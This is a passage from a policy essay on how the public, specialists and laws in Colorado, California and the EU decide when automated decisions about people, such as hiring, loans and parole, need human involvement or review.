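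In October 2025, the lab ran another deliberative poll, on Colorado's 2024 AI law, which covered systems that make or influence decisions about people. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The control groups help to separate the effect of deliberation from that of the month's news. But with such small samples, the margin of error for a difference between participants and controls is about nine points nationally and 18 in Colorado, so the Colorado comparison could detect only a very large effect.

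Colorado repealed that law seven months later. The governor had asked business, education and consumer-rights advocates to negotiate a replacement. They agreed on one after five months, ending a two-year stalemate, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. Unlike a deliberative poll, this procedure lets negotiators bargain with the organisations most likely to block a law. But ordinary job applicants were represented only by advocates, who may not share their views.

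### Who chooses the evidence, and who has to listen

Organisers of a deliberation can influence its result through the evidence they provide and the questions they ask. Meta lists the guiding questions of the forum on agents as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Both questions assume that people should use agents. The Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology and several academics checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Such checks are good at catching false statements, but they may not identify missing questions.

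*Beyond Polarization* links changes of opinion during deliberation to people adopting well-reasoned arguments. This is encouraging, but it also gives whoever selects the arguments power over the outcome. Organisers could measure that power by giving a random half of the groups a briefing written by critics of AI agents. If both halves reached similar conclusions, the choice of briefing would matter little.

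Companies can also ignore what participants tell them. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned deliberative projects, according to The Living Library's *Big Tech-Driven Deliberative Projects*. In its account of the forum on agents, Meta describes the forum as a way to understand what people expect and doesn't mention changing any product as a result. Joelle Pineau of Cohere said the conclusions underscored the importance of areas the company already focused on. That may be true, but a company that acts only on recommendations it already agreed with gives the public no authority.

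Legislators could give a deliberation more influence by promising in advance to vote on its recommendations or to publish their reasons for rejecting them. They would still make the final decision, so voters could hold them responsible for the rule.

### Letting each person choose

Developers of AI agents can let each user choose the level of autonomy instead of setting a single rule for everyone. One traveller might let an agent book any flight under $300, while another approves every booking. The two don't have to agree, and each bears most of the consequences of their own bad choices.

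Letting users set the level of autonomy doesn't work when the decisions affect someone else. If an employer sets it in its hiring software, the applicants have no choice. The law could give each applicant a right to opt out, but when 300 people compete for one job, each person's choice affects the others. If the manager is more generous than the software, applicants who opt out gain an advantage.

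Parole is harder still, because a prisoner would sensibly choose whichever decider seemed more lenient, while people outside the prison would bear part of the risk. They might reasonably want a say in the choice, but a right that belongs only to the prisoner doesn't give them one.

Under California rules that take effect on January 1, 2027, a business that uses software to make a significant decision without human involvement must offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). The business chooses which to offer, so an applicant who wants to avoid the software may get only an appeal. Colorado's new law also covers systems that only assist a person, but it provides no right to opt out (WSGR Data Advisor, *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

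### Dividing the question between specialists and the public

Another approach is to have specialists certify how well a system performs and use a public process to settle which decisions need a person. For the ambulance service, specialists would measure the error rates, and residents or their council would decide whether to keep a dispatcher.

The split stops working when people disagree about what counts as good performance. Suppose 1,000 prisoners are eligible for parole and a state is choosing between two programs. Suppose the state also knows which 200 of the prisoners would commit a new crime if released.

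| Result | Cautious program | Lenient program |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners released | 500 | 800 |
| Released, and commit a new crime | 40 | 110 |
| Kept in prison, but would have committed no crime | 340 | 110 |
| Total mistakes | 380 | 220 |

The lenient program makes fewer mistakes. But if one wrongful release is as bad as five wrongful refusals, the cautious program does better, scoring 540 (5 × 40 + 340) against the lenient one's 660 (5 × 110 + 110), where lower is better. The ranking changes when a wrongful release counts about 3.3 times as much as a wrongful refusal. Specialists can't certify either program as better until somebody sets that weight, and they can't derive it from criminology.

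The state could ask the public to set the weight first. This helps, but people may not know what they think until they see that their choice would keep 340 harmless prisoners locked up. The specialists would probably need to show the public the results and let them revise the weight a few times.

Requiring a person to take part in a decision also changes the performance that specialists are supposed to certify. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, letting people adjust an algorithm's predictions made the final predictions less accurate. A certificate for the software alone would therefore be a poor guide to how a parole board using it would perform. Specialists would have to test the combination of person and software that the public chose.

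California's rules on hiring raise a similar problem. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, a business needn't offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses a tool solely to assess whether an applicant can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An applicant's right to refuse therefore depends on whether the tool works, and somebody has to decide what counts as working, such as predicting sales figures or predicting who will stay for five years. Even an applicant who objects to being judged by any machine has no right to refuse a tool that meets these conditions.

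### What existing laws require

The EU and Colorado already have laws on automated decisions and human review, but only one of the three laws in the table is fully in effect.

| Law | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation | Limits significant decisions made entirely by machine | In effect since 2018, with changes to the regulation under negotiation |
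| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems | Applies to hiring, credit and similar uses from December 2, 2027 |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Notice, correction of data and human review after a bad outcome | Takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |

Article 22 protects people from decisions that a machine makes alone, if the effects are legal or similarly serious. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. So a bank that relies on either exception to refuse a loan by software must let the applicant reach a person.

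The European Commission proposed changes to the regulation in November 2025. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they can't start negotiating the final text until the European Parliament agrees its own position. For now, Article 22 stays as it is.

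Article 14 of the AI Act covers how companies design high-risk systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it, and the article specifically warns of automation bias. The Act counts software that ranks emergency calls as high-risk, so the ambulance service would need a system its staff could oversee. But Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each ranking. A supervisor who watches the system and can stop it might be enough, even though 75% of the residents in the example want a dispatcher to decide.

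EU legislators postponed these rules in a regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new date for hiring, credit and the other uses on the Act's main list is December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

In Colorado, a business that turns somebody down with the help of a covered system will have 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can then correct wrong facts, though not scores or predictions, and ask for human review. The Colorado General Assembly granted the right to review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a bank might argue that reviewing thousands of small refusals would cost too much. Applicants' protection will depend on how far the attorney general accepts such arguments.

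Roughly half of Americans want no AI in hiring, but all three laws allow it to assist. The laws are closer to the rule that would pass with two-thirds of the vote, although Colorado's still lets a machine make the first decision.

### The dispute over Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's attorney general, who has to spell out how the law works, published draft rules on August 11, 2026, and revised them in October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) objects to them in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

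The draft presumes that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at its output about the person and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw reasonably objects that this also catches reviewers who reached the same conclusion independently. Suppose a program and a loan officer each get 90% of applications right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of applications (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even if the officer never sees the program's output.

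But a business can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the officer independently reviewed substantial information. It seems reasonable to ask the business for the records needed to show this, because it has them and the rejected applicant doesn't.

Crenshaw also describes the law as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. This omits other parts of the legislators' definition, such as the requirement not to default to the system's output. Without them, the manager who approves every recommendation after two seconds could qualify as a reviewer after taking a training course.

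### Whether human review gives people control

A human reviewer required by law may still miss mistakes. In Kahn and colleagues' aircraft test, people accepted some of the AI's wrong advice and rejected some of its correct advice. Sele and Chugunova's participants were less likely to adjust the worst recommendations than the others.

This evidence is indirect, since none of it comes from loan officers or parole boards at work. Real reviewers have more training and information than participants in an online experiment, but they also have more cases, less time and, often, a manager who wants decisions made quickly.

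Another weakness of review on request is that it only helps people who ask for it. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses 60 applicants. If half ask for a review and the reviewer corrects half of those mistakes, 15 get their loans. The other 45 don't, even though the bank has followed the law. People who speak little English or have no time to appeal are probably less likely to ask, so review could leave the most vulnerable applicants with the least protection.

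Human review can be worthwhile even when it corrects few mistakes. Applicants may value explaining their case to a person, and a reviewer who keeps seeing the same error can report it. But a bank that reviews cases only for show gives applicants neither benefit, and may reassure them enough that they stop complaining.

Regulators could check whether a business's reviewers use their own judgment or defer to its software. A bank could have its officers judge a sample of applications before seeing the software's recommendations, which would show how often they change their minds to match it. It could also secretly reverse some recommendations and count how many the officers catch before any letters go out. The share of recommendations that officers overturn is easier to collect but harder to interpret, because a low figure could mean the officers are careless or the software is accurate.
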